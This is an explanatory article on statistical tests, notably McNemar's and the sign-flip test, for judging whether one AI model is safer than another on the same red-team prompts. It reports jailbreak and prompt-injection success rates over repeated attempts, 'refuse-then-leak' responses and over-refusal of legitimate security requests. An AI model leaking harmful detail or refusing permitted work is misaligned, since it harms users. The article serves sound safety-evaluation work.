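# Statistical tests for whether one AI model is safer than another on the same prompts

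## How two models are compared on the same prompts

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model to find out where it fails. In its simplest quantitative form, an evaluator gives the model a list of red-team prompts, written by people or other models to draw unsafe responses, and counts how many succeed. When two models are given the same list, the one with the lower count looks safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers routinely use such figures to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a fix made a system safer.

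A judge marks each model's response to each prompt as safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases. The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of prompts for which the judge marks the model's response unsafe. The same model can get a different unsafe rate with a different judge, list of prompts, or temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

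In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the open-weight Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched off and on, so each pair of "models" was the same set of weights in two modes. With thinking on, the unsafe rate of the final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest (8 billion). On the prompts for which both modes produced a final answer, paired tests found differences that were statistically significant at the conventional threshold for the three smaller sizes. The smallest of those differences was a rise of 3.2 percentage points. Distinguishing a rise of that size from chance requires looking at the outcomes prompt by prompt.

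### The paired table

Each prompt has two outcomes, one for model A and one for model B, so it falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented example with n = 200 prompts.

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A unsafe** | a = 24 | b = 22 | 46 |
| **A safe** | c = 8 | d = 146 | 154 |
| **Total** | 32 | 168 | n = 200 |

Model A has an unsafe rate of (a + b)/n = 46/200, or 23%. Model B has (a + c)/n = 32/200, or 16%. When one rate is subtracted from the other, a drops out:

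(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n = (22 − 8)/200 = 7 percentage points.

The difference between the models' rates comes entirely from the 30 prompts on which they disagree, called discordant pairs. A did worse on 22 of these and B did worse on 8. The other 170 prompts affect both rates equally.

In any paired yes-or-no data, the difference between the two "yes" totals equals the number of pairs that changed from no to yes minus the number that changed from yes to no. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example of 161 patients with myeloma, of whom 65 had a complete response before a course of therapy and 75 after it. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one, a net gain of 10, which equals 75 − 65.

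Two rates alone do not show how often the models fail on the same prompts. Unsafe counts of 46 and 32 could also arise if B failed only where A failed (b = 14, c = 0), or if the two models never failed on the same prompt (b = 46, c = 32). The gap is 7 points in every case, but a 14-to-0 split is much harder to attribute to chance than a 46-to-32 split, so a report of a paired comparison should give b and c. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of how language models handle prompts related to online scams, gives both for each pair of models.

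Two models can also have equal rates but behave differently on individual prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports two models that disagreed on 241 items of Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. One model was right on 121 of those items and the other on 120.

### Why the same prompts help

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses an exam analogy to explain the advantage of pairing. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

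The algebra is short. Let A be 1 if model A's response to a prompt is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and define B in the same way. Then, across prompts,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Variance measures how much a quantity varies from prompt to prompt. When the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, their covariance is positive, and subtracting the covariance term makes the variance of the difference smaller. If each model is tested on a separate list of prompts, there is no covariance to subtract.

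In the invented table, Var(A) is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177 and Var(B) is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134. Both models fail on 24 of the 200 prompts, or 12%. If their failures were independent, the expected share would be 0.23 × 0.16, or 3.7%. The excess, 0.083, is the covariance. Pairing therefore reduces the variance of the difference from 0.311 to 0.145. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, which is 3.9 points without pairing and 2.7 points with it. With separate lists, the evaluator would need about 430 prompts for each model to reach 2.7 points.

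Pairing helps more when both models tend to fail the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that only this shared difficulty contributes to the covariance between their scores, because the random variation in one model's sampled answers is unrelated to that in the other's. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The correlation in the invented table is 0.54. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, to pass the usual threshold in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one.

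Wang's measurements all come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open whether they apply to other kinds of evaluation. Two models with different safety training might well fail on different prompts. If they never failed on the same prompt, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error in the example would rise to 4.4 points. The paired figure would still be the right one to report, because it accounts for how much the two models' failures actually overlap.

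### Where chance comes in

If the evaluator ran the whole exercise again and got 5 points instead of 7, the change could have come from the prompts, the responses or the judge.

An equally good list of prompts would have contained different hard cases and could have produced different scores. Miller accounts for this by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The choice of questions can change scores a lot even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. A new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so the lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

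A model can also give different responses to the same prompt, because it picks its words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, five times at each of several temperatures. Another model then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, an average of 19.4% of prompts got more than one label across the five responses. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, the figure was still 7.8%, partly because arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable.

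An evaluator can reduce the noise from sampling responses by averaging several responses per prompt, but the noise from the choice of prompts remains. Miller gives an example where difficulty is spread evenly from questions that a model always gets wrong to questions that it always gets right. In that case, a second response per question removes a third of the variance of the model's score, and no number of responses removes more than two thirds. Latif and colleagues drew one response per prompt in their safety audit, so their rates contain both kinds of noise in full.

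The judge also introduces error. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times at temperature 0, and the judge still labelled those identical responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Random errors like these tend to average out over many prompts, but a judge's consistent strictness does not. When two judges labelled the same 35,005 responses in Larsen's study, they agreed on 89.1%, but one labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance and the other 8.3%. That gap of 2.7 percentage points is larger than the difference between the two modes of Qwen3 8B.

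*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that splits the variance of a model's average score by source. The terms for prompts, responses and random judging error all shrink as the number of prompts grows, but the term for a judge's consistent bias shrinks only as more judges are added. If a judge is equally harsh on both models, most of the harshness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but favouritism towards one model remains. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged five models on a test of general conversation, it placed itself joint first, while the panel of all five judges placed it last. Ordinary error bars don't account for this bias. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds in simulations that they miss the true value more often as prompts are added, because they narrow around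 a figure that still depends on the choice of judge and prompt wording.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement of no difference that the test may reject. For the invented table, the null hypothesis could be that a discordant prompt is equally likely to go against A or B. The 30 discordant prompts would then behave like 30 tosses of a fair coin, which split 22 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time.

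That 1.6%, or 0.016, is a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The sign-flip test and McNemar's test both produce p-values from paired data like this. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the significance level, a cut-off that the analyst fixes before seeing the data, usually at 0.05.

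People often read a p-value of 0.016 as a 1.6% chance that the models are equally safe. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among 25 misinterpretations. The calculation assumes that the models are equally safe (the null hypothesis), so it cannot give the probability that they are. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory tests 100 small changes to a model, of which 10 affect safety and 90 do not, and that its test detects a real difference 80% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.05, it can expect 8 significant results from the changes that affect safety and 4 or 5 from those that do not. More than a third of its significant results would then be false positives, even though each had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

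A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption failed. Greenland and colleagues point out that it may be small because the null hypothesis is false, because someone broke the study's protocol, or because someone ran several analyses and published the one with the smallest p-value.

Instead of testing a single difference between the models, an evaluator can report a confidence interval, which gives a range of differences. A 95% interval contains roughly every difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For a reasonably long list of prompts, it is usually calculated as the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example this gives 7 ± 5.3 points, or 1.7 to 12.3. Without pairing it would be 7 ± 7.7, or −0.7 to 14.7, which includes zero, so the evaluator could not rule out that the models are equally safe. The paired interval also shows how large the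 difference might be, since B may be better by less than 2 points or by more than 12.

The "95%" is the share of such intervals that would contain the true difference if evaluators computed them many times and all the assumptions held each time. Any single interval either contains the true difference or does not. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many are still too confident that the interval contains the true value.

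These calculations suit an experiment in which prompts are chosen at random and each one provides independent evidence. In real safety evaluations, people write red-team prompts, borrow them from older collections, or keep the ones that have already worked against some model. They don't draw them at random from all the prompts a model might meet, or randomly assign them to models. The outcomes are also dependent, because many lists contain prompt families, which are groups of prompts that share a scenario, template, author or source. A model that fails on one prompt in a family is more likely to fail on the others.

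## What the word "safer" is taken to mean

In the invented comparison, model B's unsafe rate was 7 percentage points lower than model A's. A significance test can show how likely chance would be to produce a gap that large, but not what the gap measures. The evaluator has to decide that beforehand by choosing an estimand, the quantity the comparison is meant to estimate. Two evaluators with different estimands can correctly rank the same two models in opposite orders.

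### Three targets

The narrowest claim is that A would fail more often than B if the evaluator ran the same 200 prompts again. It doesn't extend to other prompts. Because the prompts are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the models' responses and the judge's marks. If each model always gave the same response to the same prompt and the judge never erred, the difference would be exactly 7 points and no statistical test would be needed. This narrow claim is enough for a developer checking whether an update has reopened any known vulnerabilities.

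Most readers of a safety comparison want a broader claim about a target population, meaning all the prompts, tested or not, that the conclusion is meant to cover. For that claim, the choice of test prompts does add uncertainty. For tests of correctness, *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across all similar questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

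Even a well-defined population of prompts doesn't specify details such as how many times an attacker may try each prompt and whether the provider's filters are on. A threat model, a term from computer security, sets these by describing what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two models might be equally safe against an attacker who tries each prompt once but differ greatly against one who tries it a hundred times.

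### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model into the definition of the estimand. Their threat model has three parts. The success criteria, s, are a rule that gives 1 if a response to a given prompt counts as undesirable and 0 if it does not. The goal distribution, D, fixes how likely each harmful request is to come up. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. If the attacker gets one response per request, the estimand for a model L is

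α(L) = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], where the prompt P is drawn from D.

For a given model, α is the probability that its response to a harmful request drawn from the distribution D meets the success criteria s. Evaluators usually have no direct access to s or D, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of D. The unsafe rate is an estimate of α, and "B is safer than A" means that α(B) is lower than α(A).

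Such a comparison has to meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two values of α would be meaningful if the evaluator knew them exactly. Measurement validity means that the unsafe rates measure those values.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a hypothetical clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Some patients die in the third year whichever treatment they get, so the new treatment could show higher survival without being any better. Enrolling more patients would only produce a smaller p-value for the same meaningless difference.

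Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a well-known study of two attack methods on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The study reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for the other. The researchers had drawn 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and used a scoring model to choose which one to judge, but had drawn only one response per prompt for the second. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe response each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be unsafe. The 58-point gap therefore combines the effect of the method with the effect of hundreds of extra tries.

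Measurement validity can fail even when both models face the same number of attempts, because the prompts may not represent the intended harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used list of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. They judged seven to be borderline and two clearly harmless. A model that answered the harmless ones would get a higher unsafe rate without being less safe. Measurement validity also fails when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

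Under the framework, the evaluator still has to choose the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a precise but useless success criterion. The goal distribution D is even harder to choose, since few evaluators know how often real attackers make each kind of request. Writing down a rough D at least lets readers see the assumption and disagree with it.

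### One attempt or several

The number of attempts per prompt can alone change the result. Suppose that model A has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in ten and never fails on the rest. The evaluator sends each prompt ten times and can count failures in three ways.

| A prompt counts as a failure if | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a single response is unsafe | 10% | 10% |
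| at least one of ten responses is unsafe | 65% | 10% |
| all ten responses are unsafe | almost 0% | 10% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. On the first count the models are equally safe, on the second B is much safer, and on the third A is. A patient attacker would find A easier to break, while someone who needs a prompt that works every time would be more likely to find one for B.

Let θ be a model's chance of failing on a particular prompt. The one-shot rate is the average of θ over the prompts, and the rate for at least one failure in K independent tries is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^K. If the one-shot rate is m, the K-try rate ranges from m, when the model always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest, to 1 − (1 − m)^K, when θ is the same for every prompt. B is at the lower extreme and A is at the upper. A one-shot rate of 10% is therefore compatible with any ten-try rate between 10%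 and 65%, and an evaluator who has drawn only one response per prompt cannot tell where in that range a model lies.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently carried the same 4.7% risk in every case, the success rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The lower observed rates suggest that the risk was concentrated in some cases, while in others all 100 attempts failed.

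Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison of two models. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With up to 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Opus 5 was more robust in both cases, though the ratio between the two rates fell from about 15 to 10. The same passage also compares the 3.1% for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol with the 2.0% for up to 15 attempts on Opus 5. These are different estimands, but the comparison still favors Opus 5 because extra attempts can only raise a success rate. If the model with the higher rate had been the one facing 15 attempts, the comparison would have shown very little.

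A change in the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One method did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, it had succeeded on about 93% of requests, against 75% for the other. The paper models the spread of θ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that have never worked after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is small when many requests have almost no chance of working. The same formula applies to two models attacked with one method, so their ranking could also reverse if their spreads of θ differ.

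Even for a single model, the spread of failure rates across prompts can change with its settings. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 2 chat models, the single-try failure rate on 100 prompts stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that caused at least one failure in 49 tries kept rising. Many prompts had become less likely to cause a failure, while others had gone from practically no chance to a small one, which makes at least one failure likely over 49 tries.

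When one unsafe response among many counts as a failure, the judge's false alarms also add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the automated judge. Manual inspection gave a share of about 42%.

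The right count depends on the attacker in the threat model. "At least one of K" suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer. The one-shot rate suits an estimate of how many unsafe responses a model will produce across many separate requests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes the strictest count, in which all K attempts must succeed, for evaluators who care about attacks that work reliably. The definition of the estimand should include K in each case, because a success rate reported without it is incomplete.

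### Severity and subject

A yes-or-no grade counts a vague hint and a full set of instructions as the same failure. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) graded responses on four levels instead. They used 24 expert-written scenarios, four in each of six areas of biomedical risk. They presented each scenario in four framings, with five wordings per framing, and sent each of the resulting 480 prompts once to each of five commercial systems. Their threat model is an attacker with some scientific training who sees only the final response and cannot adapt to earlier ones. They tested the systems as customers get them, including filters, so a request that the provider blocked counted as a refusal.

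The lowest level is a refusal or safe redirection. A "conceptual" response gives general principles. A "detailed" one gives relevant materials, quantities or some of the steps, and an "executable" one gives a coherent procedure from start to finish. The table shows how many of the 480 responses reached each level.

| System | Conceptual or worse | Detailed or worse | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|
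| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 127 | 103 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 176 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 273 | 236 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 312 | 307 | 19 |

Qwen gave 71 more responses than DeepSeek that were detailed or worse, but 9 fewer that were executable. Which is safer depends on how much worse an executable response is than a detailed one. Leaving conceptual responses aside, Qwen gave 288 responses that were detailed but not executable, and DeepSeek gave 208. DeepSeek is worse overall only if one executable response does as much harm as about nine detailed ones (80 divided by 9). Someone worried about novices, who could do little with fragments, might accept that ratio, but someone worried about trained scientists who need only a missing detail might not.

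The reversal is weaker evidence than the overall gap. Each scenario supplied 20 prompts, so a single scenario could account for all 9 extra executable responses. Zhu and colleagues report significance tests between pairs of systems only for the detailed-or-worse rate.

The ranking also changes with the subject. Claude's detailed-or-worse rate was 9.2% overall, against 21.5% for GPT, but in human gene editing Claude gave 24 such responses to 80 prompts and GPT gave 11. GPT gave more in four of the other five areas, including laboratory safety, where it gave 37 and Claude gave 9. Neither gave any on pathogen biology. A hospital's gene-therapy group could reasonably reach a different conclusion from a university choosing one system for all its laboratories, though the group would be relying on only four scenarios.

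The overall rates weight the six areas equally because each has 80 prompts. Zhu and colleagues caution that this does not make the areas equally representative of biomedical risk. With the other five areas weighted equally, Claude's overall rate would exceed GPT's only if gene editing made up more than about 53% of the target population. The overall ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, even though it reverses in gene editing.

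Which model counts as safer also depends on how the request is framed. DeepSeek did worse than Gemini across all four framings combined, but when the prompt asked the system to play a role, DeepSeek gave 23 detailed-or-worse responses out of 120 and Gemini gave 40.

### One average or a profile

Zhu and colleagues argue against reducing biomedical safety to a single score, because two systems with similar averages may fail on quite different requests. Averaging also involves a hidden value judgement, because counting every detailed-or-worse response once gives an executable procedure the same weight as a partial list of materials.

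There is still a good case for a single number. A buyer has to choose one system, and a regulator needs a threshold. A profile with six subjects and three levels of severity gives 18 comparisons between two systems, and someone who wants to favour one system can probably find a comparison that supports it. Each comparison also rests on less data than the overall average does. A sensible compromise is to name one main measure before the test and report the profile beside it. Zhu and colleagues made the detailed-or-worse rate their primary measure and reported the rest as supplementary results.

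Sometimes two models' profiles are enough to rank them without any weights. In the BioDisclose counts, Claude did better than Qwen at every level of severity, in every subject and in every framing, so any sensible weighting would put Claude ahead on these prompts. Claude and GPT can't be ranked this way because of their gene-editing results, and neither can Qwen and DeepSeek because of their executable responses.

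A profile is easier to misread when it compares subjects within one model than when it compares two models on the same prompts, because prompts can vary in difficulty between subjects. Claude's rate was 30% on gene editing and zero on synthetic biology, but the gene-editing prompts may have been harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. This objection does not apply if the prompts in each subject reflect what users ask, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

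### Refusing and being safe

Many evaluations treat a refusal as safe and any other response as unsafe. Under that rule, a model that refused every prompt would have an unsafe rate of zero. The rule also counts some safe responses as unsafe and some unsafe responses as safe.

A response may open with a refusal and then give the dangerous details. Zhu and colleagues call this "refuse-then-leak" and grade such responses on what they disclose. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would mark them safe. Other responses answer a suspicious-looking request without doing harm. For example, one of the "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

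Some newer models give more answers of this second kind by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give, so the model has less reason to refuse. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. A judge that counted only refusals as safe could rate o3 as the safer model. A yes-or-no judge with a better definition of harm would still not record that the failures had become less severe.

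A model can also fail by refusing too much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A test using only red-team prompts would show the improvement but not the additional refusals of legitimate requests. Some evaluators would count those refusals as a harm, for instance when a system administrator cannot get help fixing a vulnerability. Others would record them separately as a loss of usefulness. Separate scores are easier to interpret, because a combined score could stay the same while a model became both more dangerous and more helpful.

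Grading the content of a response does not measure harm directly either. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the disclosed information was correct or whether anyone could act on it, so a fluent but wrong protocol could count as executable, while a short, accurate hint could count as conceptual. They estimate how much technical detail a system discloses. Judging physical danger from that estimate requires evidence that the 480 prompts cannot supply.

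## The sign-flip test and McNemar's test

The sign-flip test assumes that the two models respond alike to each prompt, so it makes no difference which response came from which model. An evaluator swaps the two models' results on some of the prompts, recalculates the gap between the models, and repeats this for every possible set of swaps. If few of the recalculated gaps are as large as the observed gap, chance is a poor explanation for the observed gap. The test works with severity grades and with safe-or-unsafe marks, and in the second case it is identical to the exact form of McNemar's test.

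### How the sign-flip test works

Suppose a judge grades each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a complete dangerous procedure. Let Xᵢ be model A's grade on prompt i and Yᵢ be model B's. The difference Dᵢ = Xᵢ − Yᵢ is positive if A did worse on that prompt and negative if B did.

The null hypothesis is that the two models respond alike to each prompt. More precisely, their grades are exchangeable, which means that swapping them leaves their joint probability unchanged:

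P(Xᵢ = x, Yᵢ = y) = P(Xᵢ = y, Yᵢ = x).

For example, A getting a 3 and B a 1 is exactly as likely as A getting a 1 and B a 3. A difference of +2 is then as likely as a difference of −2, and in general P(Dᵢ = d) = P(Dᵢ = −d). Prompts can still differ in difficulty. Both models might refuse one prompt almost every time and answer another in full, and the grades don't have to follow a bell curve. (Two models can also be equally safe on average without responding alike to each prompt, which is a weaker null hypothesis.)

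The evaluator therefore keeps the size of each difference and treats its sign as the toss of a fair coin. With n prompts there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, and if the tosses are independent, every pattern has the same probability. The procedure is:

1. Subtract B's grade from A's on every prompt and add up the differences.
2. Go through all 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs, adding up the differences again for each one.
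3. Count the patterns whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed sum. The observed pattern is one of them.
4. Divide that count by 2ⁿ to get the p-value.

The average difference would give the same p-value as the sum, because the number of prompts never changes.

This procedure limits false positives without any assumption about the sizes of the differences. At most 5% of the patterns can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the null hypothesis is true, every pattern is equally likely to be the observed one, so the chance of a false positive is at most 5%. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020) proves this for a wider class of tests. The proof requires the swaps to form a group, so that one swap followed by another is always a swap in the set. This ensures that the evaluator compares the result with the same set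 of sums whichever pattern occurred.

Leaving out some of the swaps can make the test invalid. Hemerik and Goeman mention studies that compared two groups using only the shuffles that moved exactly half of each group's members to the other group. Those shuffles don't form a group in the mathematical sense, and tests that use them tend to produce far too many false positives.

The patterns are equally likely only if the signs on different prompts are independent. If all the prompts were rewordings of one scenario, a quirk in A's training could push every difference in the same direction. In the extreme case, there would be only two equally likely patterns, all as observed or all reversed, and the p-value would be 1 no matter how many rewordings the list contained. Evaluators may therefore need to flip the signs of a whole prompt family together.

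### An example with eight prompts

Here are invented grades for two models on eight prompts.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's grade | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| B's grade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A minus B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Prompt 4 has a difference of zero, so flipping its sign changes nothing. That leaves seven differences and 2⁷ = 128 patterns. (Including prompt 4 would double both the number of patterns and the number of extreme ones, so the p-value would stay the same.)

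If all seven signs were positive, the sum would be 11. Making a difference negative lowers the sum by twice its size. The sum therefore stays at 9 or above only if no difference is negative, which is one pattern, or if exactly one of the four differences of size 1 is negative, which is four patterns. Another five patterns are the mirror images of these and have sums of −9 or below. The p-value is therefore

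p = 10/128 = 0.078.

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the result is not significant.

An evaluator who had planned to look only for evidence that A is worse could count just the five patterns with sums of 9 or above. The one-sided p-value would then be 5/128, or 0.039, which is significant. The evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because picking the more promising direction afterwards doubles the false positive rate.

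Small tests like this also produce fewer false positives than the cut-off suggests. For differences of these sizes, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, and the next lowest is 0.078. A test at the 0.05 level would therefore reject a true null hypothesis only 1.6% of the time.

### The same data marked safe or unsafe

Now suppose the judge marks every response graded 1 or higher as unsafe. A's response is unsafe and B's is safe on six prompts (b = 6 in the paired table), the reverse is true on one (c = 1), and both responses to prompt 4 are unsafe.

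Each discordant pair now has a difference of +1 or −1. Under the null hypothesis these signs are again tosses of a fair coin, so the number of pairs that go against A has a binomial distribution. The exact McNemar test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. If s is the smaller of b and c, then for an uneven split

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, s)] / 2^(b + c),

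where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of m. With seven discordant pairs, one pattern gives a 7-to-0 split against A and seven patterns give a 6-to-1 split. Doubling these eight patterns to include both directions gives p = 16/128 = 0.125.

The severity grades lowered the p-value from 0.125 to 0.078. When only the signs count, the split is 6 to 1 whichever of the seven discordant pairs is the exception. When severity counts, a pattern with one exception is as extreme as the observed one only if the exception is one of the four mild differences. For example, if the exception were prompt 5, where A gave a complete procedure and B refused, the sum would fall to 5. Three patterns in each direction therefore no longer count toward the p-value.

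Severity can also weaken the evidence. Suppose B rather than A had given the complete procedure on prompt 5, and A rather than B had given the mild unsafe response on prompt 6. The split would still be 6 to 1 against A, and McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.125. But the sum of the differences would be only 5, because B's single failure would be as bad as any of A's. Of the 128 patterns, 52 would be at least as extreme, for a p-value of 0.41.

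Summing the grades also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as serious as the step from 2 to 3. That assumption doesn't matter in the original example, where any scale that keeps the four grades in order gives 0.078. It could matter a lot in other data, so the evaluator should choose the score for each grade in advance.

Severity grades are also useful when both models fail. If A gives a complete procedure and B gives a vague hint, the prompt has no effect on McNemar's test because both responses are unsafe, but the sign-flip test counts a difference of 2.

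### The chi-square version

Many papers and software packages use an approximation to the exact test. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair adds +1 or −1 to b − c with equal probability. The total therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of b + c. When there are many discordant pairs, it roughly follows a normal distribution, so

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and the difference is significant at the 0.05 level if χ² is above 3.84. A common refinement, Yates' correction, subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. This allows for the fact that b and c can only be whole numbers.

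| Discordant pairs | Exact p | Chi-square p | Chi-square p with Yates' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.131 |
| 9 to 2 | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 22 to 8 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

With four discordant pairs, the uncorrected formula gives a significant result for an outcome that four coin tosses produce one time in eight. With 30 discordant pairs, as in the 200-prompt example, all three versions lead to the same conclusion. MedCalc's *McNemar test*, a page of software documentation, gives the conventional advice to use the chi-square version only with at least 25 discordant pairs. This rule doesn't depend on the total number of prompts, so two models that disagree on four prompts out of 5,000 should still be compared with the exact test.

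The 9-to-2 split comes from *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026), which tested seven models on medical cases, once in a clean form and once with complications such as a patient who contradicts the laboratory results. On the 40 cases with contradictions, the model Qwen3-8B abandoned a correct judgement nine times and corrected a wrong one twice. Here the pairs were two versions of a case given to one model, but the arithmetic is the same. The reported p-value of 0.065 matches the exact test. The uncorrected chi-square formula would have made the result significant.

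A paper that mentions only "McNemar's test" may have used any of the three versions. StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* notes that the standard function in the widely used statistical language R applies the chi-square formula with Yates' correction by default. If the paper gives b and c, readers can calculate the exact p-value themselves.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake argue that the exact test is too cautious. It rejects a true null hypothesis much less often than 5% of the time, so it also misses real differences. They favour either the uncorrected chi-square test or a "mid-p" version of the exact test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a 6 to 1 split, the mid-p value is 0.070. They judge the chi-square test by its error rate across many experiments, in which the number of discordant pairs varies. That rate gives little assurance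 about a result with only four discordant pairs, so the exact test is the safer choice for very small counts.

### The smallest possible p-value

The number of discordant pairs limits how small the p-value can be. With k discordant pairs, only two of the 2ᵏ possible patterns have every pair going the same way, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ. That minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, for five discordant pairs and 2/64, or about 0.031, for six. An evaluator who finds only five discordant pairs therefore can't get a significant result at the 0.05 level, however many prompts were tested.

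Each pair that goes in A's favor raises the number that must go against A for the exact test to reach 0.05. The next table shows these numbers.

| Pairs against B | Pairs needed against A | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

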